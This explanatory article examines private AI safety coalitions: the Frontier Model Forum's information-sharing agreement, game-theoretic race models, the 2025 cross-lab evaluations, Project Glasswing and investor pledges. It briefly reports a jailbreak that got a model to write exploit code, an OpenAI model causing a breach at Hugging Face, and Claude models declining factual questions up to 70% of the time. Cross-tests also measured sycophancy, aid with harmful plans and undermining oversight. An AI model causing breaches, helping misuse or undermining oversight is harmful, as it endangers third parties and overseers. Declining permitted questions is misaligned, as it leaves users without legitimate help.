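# Private coalitions of AI developers and investors on safety commitments

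## What makes a private safety promise binding?

In private coalitions on AI safety, companies that build advanced AI systems, sometimes together with their investors, agree among themselves how to limit the dangers of their products. Some members promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Others promise to let external evaluators, which are organisations outside the company, test their models or check their safeguards. In September 2026, several chief executives called for slower development overall. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required them. A voluntary commitment can still be binding, which means that others can detect a breach and that the breach brings a penalty the company cannot waive alone.

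Much of the bargaining happens in closed forums: meetings, bodies or channels whose members exchange information or agree positions without publishing the proceedings.

### The parties

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Cloud and chip companies sell to these developers and also own stakes in them. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so Google both competes with Anthropic and profits from it. The chip maker Nvidia has bought shares in several of its customers. Venture funds buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them later at a higher price. Institutional shareholders, such as pension funds and asset managers, mostly hold shares in the listed companies.

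Developers want money and computing capacity from investors. Investors want growth that justifies the price they paid, but they also want to avoid an accident or lawsuit that wipes out their stake. Developers mainly want assurance from one another that rivals will not take their customers during the months they spend on testing. These aims conflict. For example, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings in the same weeks that their leaders called for a slower pace, although OpenAI said it would not list that year.

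### Six legal forms

The coalitions differ in where the duty comes from and in who could take a member to task over it.

| Form | Source of the duty | Who can normally enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit membership | The association's bylaws | The association, up to expulsion |
| Contract between firms | An exchange of promises that courts recognise | The other party |
| Signed pledge | A public statement | Nobody directly, though consumer-protection agencies may pursue false claims |
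| Informal working group | An understanding among those who attend | Nobody |
| Charter or share terms | The company's founding documents or its agreements with shareholders | Shareholders or directors, in some cases a state attorney general |
| Government-hosted accord | A text that companies sign before officials | Nobody in court, unless a statute takes the text up |

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, is an example of the first form. An example of the informal working group is the cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which OpenAI acknowledged in mid-September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

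Legal form is a weak guide to a promise's strength, though, even for the contract, which looks like the firmest arrangement in the table. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relayed a report that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities. Each would get access through the other's API (the interface through which customers' software calls a model), and neither would keep the data. If they signed it, a court could hold either company to those terms. But members of the public would normally have no rights under it, the companies could cancel it at any time by mutual agreement, and none of the terms in Rai's account would let one company stop the other from selling a model that failed.

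In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite the clause as a way for a company to avoid a harmful race. Despite its name, the Charter is a published statement of principles, and a shareholder seeking an enforceable term would have to look in the certificate of incorporation.

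### Five tests

*The Concept of Legalization*, an international relations paper by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, rates agreements between states on obligation (are the parties legally bound?), precision (do the rules define the required conduct unambiguously?) and delegation (do third parties have authority over the rules?). Private promises call for slightly different questions, because a company can suffer for a breach without going to court and often writes its own rules.

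1. Is the duty specific? A promise to "put safety first" forbids nothing. A promise to finish a named test before release tells everyone what a breach would look like.
2. Can outsiders verify it? Somebody who does not work for the members has to be able to see whether they complied.
3. Is there a penalty? A fine, expulsion or the loss of a contract all count, so long as the cost does not depend on the offender's consent.
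4. Can a member leave or rewrite it freely? A company that can edit its policy on Tuesday can be in full compliance on Wednesday.
5. Can anyone outside the group enforce it? Members who have all broken a rule together have little reason to punish one another.

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 on lacked two things that help make a promise binding: terms suited to each company and an adequate way for the public to check compliance. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), sixteen companies signed essentially the same list, although they do very different things. Some that hardly develop models at all promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the text gave the public no way to check what any company had done.

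A low score can be deliberate. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states, firms and activists often prefer arrangements with less precision, weaker obligation and weaker delegation. AI developers can have good reason to do the same, because a demanding test may become trivial within months and a rigid rule could lock in the wrong precaution. But a company that wants room to cheat will ask for the same loose wording as one that wants room to adapt.

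### Why firms that prefer caution may still race

Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, explain why AI developers may not be careful even if every one of them sincerely prefers a world where all are. Customers, courts and regulators normally make a company pay for unsafe products. With AI those pressures are weaker, since buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and many of the harms fall on people who never bought it. Competition then raises the value of speed, and money spent on precaution can't be spent on arriving first. The result is a collective action problem in which all would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

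The standard model of such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher devised the game around 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the version below, the players are two AI developers, and Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters for the basic point.

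| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both holding back.

Trust does not help in this version. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint earns A 3p on average, and racing earns 5p + (1 − p), which is larger for every p from 0 to 1, so A will race even if it is certain that B will hold back. A smaller reward for racing alone would help. If that reward were 2 instead of 5, restraint would be the better choice whenever p exceeded one half, and talks that build confidence could then lead A to hold back. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that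 favour cooperation. The other four concern the payoffs: a high value of joint restraint, a small loss from being the only careful firm, a small gain from being the only careless one, and a bad outcome when everybody races.

If a firm that races is caught with probability q and then suffers a penalty F, racing against a careful rival earns it 5 − qF on average, so restraint is better once qF exceeds 2. Against a racing rival, restraint is better once qF exceeds 1, so above 2 it is better whatever the rival does. The penalty must therefore exceed 8 if the probability of detection is 0.25, which is more than the 5 that undetected racing earns against a careful rival, but only 2.5 if the probability is 0.8. Because better verification reduces the penalty needed, a coalition that is unwilling to punish its members harshly has more reason to allow inspections.

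A penalty that is too small can protect whichever firm breaks the rule first. If the penalty qF is 1.5, a firm still does better by racing when its rival is careful (3.5 rather than 3), but does worse by racing when its rival is also racing (−0.5 rather than 0). The game then tends towards one firm racing while the other holds back.

### Repetition

Developers compete again with every new model, so a firm that cheats now may lose future profit even without an outside penalty. Suppose each firm holds back until its rival races, then races in every later round. The discount factor δ is the value to a firm today of one unit of payoff received a round later. Permanent restraint earns 3 each round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a firm will keep its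 promise if it values next round's profit at least half as much as today's.

This result assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If a cheat gains for two rounds before the rival finds out, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the same conclusion with a much richer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a cheat builds a larger lead before its rival can respond.

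It also depends on there being no last round. If both firms know when the game ends, neither can threaten to retaliate after the final round, so both race in it. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this unravelling the Chainstore Paradox. Even an endless game doesn't guarantee cooperation, because endless racing is also a stable outcome. The last-round problem is a real worry for AI, because a company that thought its next model would give it a lead nobody could close would treat that round as the last. Askell and colleagues concede that very rapid progress would bring developers closer to a game played once.

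### What two equal firms leave out

The example has two firms in identical positions which agree about what is at stake. None of that is true of the industry.

More firms usually make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest formal model of an AI race, has n teams each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, with e = 1 meaning that it is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of d/n, from the cases where the team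 would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk for two teams to zero.

Having many firms also encourages free riding, in which a firm gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect for three labs, using illustrative figures and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed taken from a published scenario. If one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the others cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule holding all three to that level would lower it to 6%. A voluntary promise to adopt that level would not hold in Gan's model, because every lab would gain by speeding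 up again.

How safely a developer acts can depend on whether it is ahead or behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can take more precautions the larger its lead, but fewer if the second team is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the players who lagged were the ones who took the risks, although this finding came from exploratory analysis and the players endangered only themselves. A promise that suits the leader may therefore seem to a lagging developer like an agreement to stay behind.

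Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms facing the same risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. At low risk, the firms race; at high risk, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium; and in between, either outcome can persist. So self-interest alone can sometimes produce caution, which the payoff table above rules out by assumption. But real executives disagree widely about the risk, and a firm that believes the danger is small will read its rival's proposal for joint restraint as a commercial manoeuvre.

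The models even differ on whether firms should know more about each other. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, knowing rivals' capabilities generally raises the danger (from one half to two thirds in the two-team case above), while in Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy is harmful. The difference is probably due to timing. Teams that choose once can use the information only to work out how much risk they must take to win, whereas firms that move repeatedly can use it to respond when a rival cheats. This suggests that sharing information about capabilities is of doubtful value to a coalition unless its members can also respond to what they learn.

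### Evidence from behind closed doors

Applying the tests to real coalitions requires facts that members have good reasons to withhold. Members guard trade secrets, worry about antitrust law (which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition), and exchange some information that would help an attacker. Investment contracts between private companies are also rarely public.

News of the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind emerged in a typical way. The Information, a technology news site, reported them first. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at private conversations in an interview, and that reports of his remarks to staff followed. Then OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed to reporters that the talks had been going on for several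 weeks. On their content, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays only that they "appear" to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, which is a journalist's inference.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* attributes the plan for a joint standards body to "people familiar with the matter". A participant later confirmed the central claim, but the details still deserve less weight, because a reader cannot tell whether the sources favour the plan or hope to stop it, and the plan may change before anyone signs. Repetition by other outlets adds no evidence when they draw on the same report, as they usually do.

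On-record statements come from a named source, so a company faces some consequences if they turn out false. They are good evidence that talks exist and of what a company wants the public to believe, but poor evidence that it has given anything up, unless the statement is against its own interest, as when a developer discloses a failure. Published texts are the best source for the first, third and fourth tests, since one can read what the duty is, what follows a breach and how a member may leave. They don't show whether anybody kept the promise, and the useful witnesses to that are people with access to the company and no stake in the answer.

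## How do rival labs cooperate behind closed doors?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Members use it to tell one another about dangerous flaws and abilities in their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes rivals, around a model it did not want to release to everyone.

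### How the Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks for the organisation: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. It falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, but says it does not lobby.

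Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives oversee it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. OpenAI's director is its head of national security policy. In *Our purpose*, the Forum's launch text, the founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, and the Forum still expected to have one in a 2024 version of *Our mission*. By September 2026 it had removed that statement. It may have set up a board and let it lapse, or never set one up, but the only overseers it now describes work for the companies whose safety it is supposed to improve.

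The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member, according to the annual report. This pays for a small staff who write reports and run meetings, but it would not cover inspections of six companies of this size, which the Forum does not claim to do.

The Forum's four founding companies started the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme for outside research, in late 2023 with three philanthropic foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant paid for the research group SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions, some with laboratory photographs, to measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Outsiders can use tests like this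 to check a developer's claims, so the fund is probably the Forum's most useful contribution to verification. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally managed the fund. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so a body that the developers control now manages grants for research into their own models.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a firm somewhat behind the leaders can still qualify. The September 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* also requires an applicant to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, and support research that includes third-party evaluations.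 The applicant must also show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

These conditions are stricter than a general pledge to be responsible, but they apply when a company joins. The company must show that a review could stop a release, but it does not have to show that one ever has. The published conditions do not explain what happens to a member that later weakens its guidelines.

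### The agreement of March 2025

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also made some trial runs. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other firms.

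The agreement covers three kinds of information:

1. Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
2. Threats: attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and how they operate.
3. Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

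Suppose testers at Google find a prompt that gets weapons advice out of Google's model, and suspect it would work on rival models too. They may pass it in confidence to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who may use it only for the purposes their agreement permits. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better threat detection, safety evaluations and repairs to a company's own systems. Microsoft could train its model to refuse the prompt, but it could not use what it learned about Google's model to build a better product.

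The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it gives no details. The narrow scope of the sharing presumably reduces the antitrust risk considerably, since none of the three categories covers prices, customers or release dates. Even so, the companies seem unsure where the legal limits lie. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

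Restrictions on use are hardest to apply to the third category. If a firm learns that a rival's model has become much better at hacking, it can promise to use that information only for safety, but its executives will still know it when they next decide how fast to move. Judging by the formal race models, such knowledge is of doubtful value unless firms can also respond to it, and the agreement doesn't provide for a joint response, such as a delay that all members would observe.

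Sharing also remains voluntary after a company signs. The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement "enables" signatories to share, and none of its public descriptions mentions a duty to disclose. Its *FMF Information Sharing* links to an announcement, a progress update and a brief, but not to the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that kept a dangerous discovery to itself would be in breach.

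### What members have shared

In its February 2026 *Progress Update* on the first year, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of it to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that can serve both harmless and harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the membership next.

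The update does not include the number of items shared, any specific case, or how long warnings took to arrive. It also does not break the sharing down by company, so one member might have supplied nearly everything. In May the Forum added that sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but again gave no example. Yearly totals and typical delays would be of little use to an attacker, so security alone does not explain why the Forum leaves them out.

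Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor secretly trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. According to an April 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by Claw Times, an anonymous website, OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

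The safety argument for this cooperation is that a distilled copy gains the original model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole explained in his testimony. But distillation also reduces the companies' sales, so they would have had reason to fight it together even if they cared nothing for safety. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when doing so hurt them commercially.

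### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. In *incident response*, the affected company leads the work of containing and repairing the damage.

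A company that discovers a jailbreak may warn its rivals. If somebody then uses the jailbreak to attack a power company, the developer may have to notify a regulator while its engineers try to block the technique. The Frontier Model Forum deals with the warnings between companies. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

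The Forum also wants to keep the first two apart. It argues that companies would share less if telling a rival about a flaw could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. This is a fair point about near misses, which are useful to learn from but which few engineers would volunteer if each one started an official inquiry. The drawback is that six companies may know of a serious weakness while the authorities do not, and the companies' voluntary agreement does nothing to change that.

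### The incidents of summer 2026

In June 2026 one member, Amazon, found a jailbreak in a model made by another, Anthropic, in which Amazon is also a large investor. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, describes these events.

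The talks before the ban were private, and most accounts of them come from interested parties. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had been in contact with White House officials. Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions.

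The first category of the Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks of frontier models. Yet Anthropic's account does not mention the Forum, and no known public report shows that Amazon sent its finding through the Forum's channel. If Amazon did use the channel, the two companies still failed to agree on how serious the flaw was before the government acted. Otherwise, a Forum member bypassed the channel in the kind of case it was built to handle.

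The second incident affected Hugging Face, a company outside the membership that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a breach there. The agreement restricts sharing to members, so Hugging Face had no right to any warning they might have shared. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but told Axios that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

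Here too, there is no known public evidence that anyone used the Forum's channel. On 10 September, the Forum's list of publications contained nothing on either incident. This lack of evidence proves little, because a confidential channel that worked well would leave no public trace.

### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in the summer of 2025 and went further than the Forum's agreement by publishing their findings, in parallel reports released that August. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies gave each other access through their APIs and relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the test prompts.

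Anthropic looked mainly at whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with harmful plans or undermine human oversight. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to help in simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. But o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on many measures. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions contradicted them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

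Anthropic's admission about o3 deserves some trust, since the company gained nothing by praising a competitor. The scores are a poor way to rank the models, though, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew those models' weak points. Neither company shared its model weights or any unreleased models with the other. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that same August. Customers were already using every model in the study, so even a terrible result could not have delayed a launch. In 2026, the two companies were reportedly negotiating a contract that would make cross-testing a continuing obligation, but it too would cover commercial models.

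### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Meserole told Congress that it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of those skills. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

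At the launch, Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to about forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. OpenAI, which was not a named partner, runs a separate programme for trusted security specialists.

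The Forum's members have equal seats on its board. In Glasswing, Anthropic owns the model and sets the terms on which the other members get access. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it limited access to a few Glasswing partners, for defensive work only. The government then gained a say in who could use the model, and on 26 June it approved access for a set of US organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating over the rest, including the partners abroad.

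Glasswing also became a place to draft common rules. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was, and began writing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which the company may raise at its discretion but not lower.

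The baseline for the first question changes as technology improves. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have scored high at the time, but it would score zero now because every scanner can detect the flaw. This matters to the June dispute because Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which makes the incident that led to the ban minor on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason for someone else to control the scale.

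Later in 2026 the Forum published its own rating scheme, with four very similar headings, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The overlap makes it likely that the second scheme grew out of the first, though neither organisation has said so. Representatives of five members praised the scheme in the announcement, but no representative of Meta appeared. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. A common scale could eventually support a precise promise, such as a deadline for fixing every flaw above a certain level, but the Forum's announcement attaches no duty to any rating.

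### The five tests applied

| Test | Forum's agreement | Cross-evaluation of 2025 | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Precise on what members may share and how they may use it, but no published duty to share | Tests on named models, but no duty to act on the results | Partners must keep to defensive work; Anthropic has no fixed rule on whom to admit or when to release |
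| Can outsiders verify it? | No | Partly, since both firms published results and the models were public | Little, beyond what Anthropic and its partners choose to publish |
| Is there a penalty? | None published | Only embarrassment | Anthropic can withdraw a partner's access, but partners have no published sanction against Anthropic |
| Can a member leave or rewrite it freely? | Members promise three years of funding, but decide for themselves what to share | Nothing to leave, as it was a single exercise | Anthropic can change the terms |
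| Can anyone outside enforce it? | No | No | Not under its own terms |

Glasswing does best on penalties, but its penalties don't restrain the developer. Anthropic can punish a bank that misuses Mythos, but the bank can't stop Anthropic from selling Mythos to the public. In June, the government restrained Anthropic using its power over exports, which didn't depend on the consortium's rules.

The cross-evaluation put useful pressure on both companies even though it had no meaningful rules, because each knew that a competitor would publish its model's failures. In the earlier payoff model, this raised the probability of detection and left the penalty to customers and journalists. The arrangement can work as long as both companies keep agreeing to be tested, but one that expected an embarrassing result could decline the next round.

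### Is the secrecy necessary?

The companies have four main reasons for meeting in private. The first is candour. Engineers will describe their failures more freely if they do not expect a regulator, a plaintiff or a rival's sales team to use what they say against them, and the Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear this. The second is security, since attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this concern by giving its lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential. The third is speed. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels", as Axios reported in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. The fourth is trade secrets, because details of how a safeguard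 failed can reveal how a company built its model.

These reasons apply to technical detail, but they do not justify keeping the text of the agreement private, or the number of warnings each member sent. In March 2025 the Forum suggested three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that companies should keep to themselves. It could apply the same idea to its own channel and let a few independent experts read the full record.

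Smaller developers have a different complaint. If a jailbreak works on many models, the six members can repair theirs while a start-up with the same weakness is not told about it, and attackers will turn to whichever models are still vulnerable. The start-up also has no say in the practices that customers or regulators may later expect it to follow. Glasswing creates a similar divide among users of AI, since a software company with early access to Mythos can fix its products before a competitor can. This is one source of the antitrust objections to Glasswing. Anthropic can reply that sharing more widely would make the model or its findings more likely to leak. That is a strong argument for restricting a model that can write working attacks, but a much weaker one for withholding a warning that a known jailbreak needs a repair. The Forum appears to accept this distinction, since it has said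 it will try sharing with outsiders, but it will start with other frontier developers, so a small firm that builds on an older model would still have to wait.

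## What have investors promised?

In 2023, dozens of venture capital firms signed the first joint safety promise by investors. It was aimed at start-ups, which the Frontier Model Forum mostly leaves out, and it set no penalty for breaking it. Investors can bind a company through funding contracts, board seats, share classes and charters. At Anthropic and OpenAI, some of these terms concern safety, although the founders or state officials seem to have wanted them more than the investors did.

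### The venture pledge of 2023

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a coalition of investors and technology executives, organised the pledge. Hemant Taneja, managing director of the venture firm General Catalyst, founded RIL with two former executives of Stripe, a payments company that General Catalyst had funded. Taneja presented the plan at a conference on 3 October 2023. *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use* (Confino, 2023) described the plan at the time as a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading venture firms.

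The Commerce Department claimed a smaller role. In Axios's *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, a senior official said the department had given RIL feedback about its own priorities and called such commitments a possible "bridge to regulation". RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, said the group spoke with Biden administration officials several times before releasing the text. These accounts describe consultation on a private document, with no agreement by the department to check what the signatories did afterwards.

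Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo joined RIL for the launch in San Francisco. Axios counted 35 investors at the time, and the named signatories included General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Bain Capital Ventures and Institutional Venture Partners. The number later passed 100, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, though this includes some signatories that were not venture funds. In October, some early signatories asked RIL not to name them. A firm that signs anonymously loses nothing by breaking its commitments, because the public doesn't know it made them.

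The pledge has five commitments, which investors are to weigh when they examine a company and to encourage in the companies they fund:

1. Set up internal governance for AI, covering risk, privacy and security.
2. Be open about how the company builds its AI systems and makes decisions about them.
3. Forecast the risks and benefits of the technology.
4. Audit and test products for safety.
5. Keep making improvements.

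An accompanying document, the Responsible AI Protocol, gives start-ups step-by-step instructions and testing tools for each commitment. RIL based the protocol on guidelines it had developed with academics, civil-society groups and the Commerce Department. The protocol makes the promise easier to carry out, but the commitments set no minimum standard. A start-up that wrote a page on risks and ran one test of its own design could reasonably claim to have met the third and fourth commitments.

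Confino's early account described stricter terms, under which signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make the resulting improvements. Axios described the framework as something investors would "consider" during due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying into a company. The published text is closer to the Axios version.

RIL's members gave commercial reasons for signing. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said his firm wanted its companies' products to be widely adopted, which would require people to feel comfortable with AI. RIL's advisers argued that large companies had teams for responsible AI while start-ups had none. A person close to the project told Confino that the organisers wanted to keep the largest companies from shaping regulation in their own favour. Axios noted that some venture investors hoped to head off top-down regulation.

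A venture fund also had a reason to refuse. Funds compete to invest in the most promising start-ups, and a founder with several offers can pick the investor who asks the fewest questions. A fund that insisted on audits might lose the deal without making the start-up any safer. A fund that pledges only encouragement avoids this problem, because it can drop the subject whenever a founder objects.

Venture firms also rarely control the companies they fund, as Axios pointed out, although several firms together may hold a majority of the shares. They would usually have to act together to force a test on an unwilling founder, and the pledge did not commit them to acting together.

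In a note advising companies, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted that signatories would start to ask start-ups for risk forecasts, testing protocols and evidence of red-teaming, in which hired testers attack a product to find its weak points. Neither the note nor the launch coverage contains an example of a fund that turned down a company over safety or changed its standard investment contract after signing. Either would be evidence that the commitments had an effect.

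### A pledge aimed at contracts

A separate group of 21 investors, many of them specialists in defence and cybersecurity, came closer to enforceable terms. They include Shield Capital, Ballistic Ventures and the NATO Innovation Fund. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* lists 14 commitments, which apply when a signatory leads a new investment. The lead investor normally negotiates the terms for the others, so it is well placed to make requests of the company.

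Two of the commitments directly concern the dangers of AI models. Signatories are to ensure that their companies test models robustly and try to prevent misuse. They are also to ensure that companies identify and reduce risks such as "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities", and share information with the appropriate bodies. Where appropriate, investors may write the commitments into the investment contract or pursue them through the board.

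The word "may" leaves the decision with the investor. Any contract term is also supposed to let the company choose its own method, and the signatories promise only their "best efforts" to achieve the goals "if at all possible". Most of the document is about keeping technology away from hostile states, and one of its firmest duties is to require compliance with US sanctions, which is already a legal obligation. Still, a signatory that put a testing duty into a contract would create an obligation a court could enforce, which no signatory of the RIL pledge had promised to do.

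### The toolkit and survey of 2025–2026

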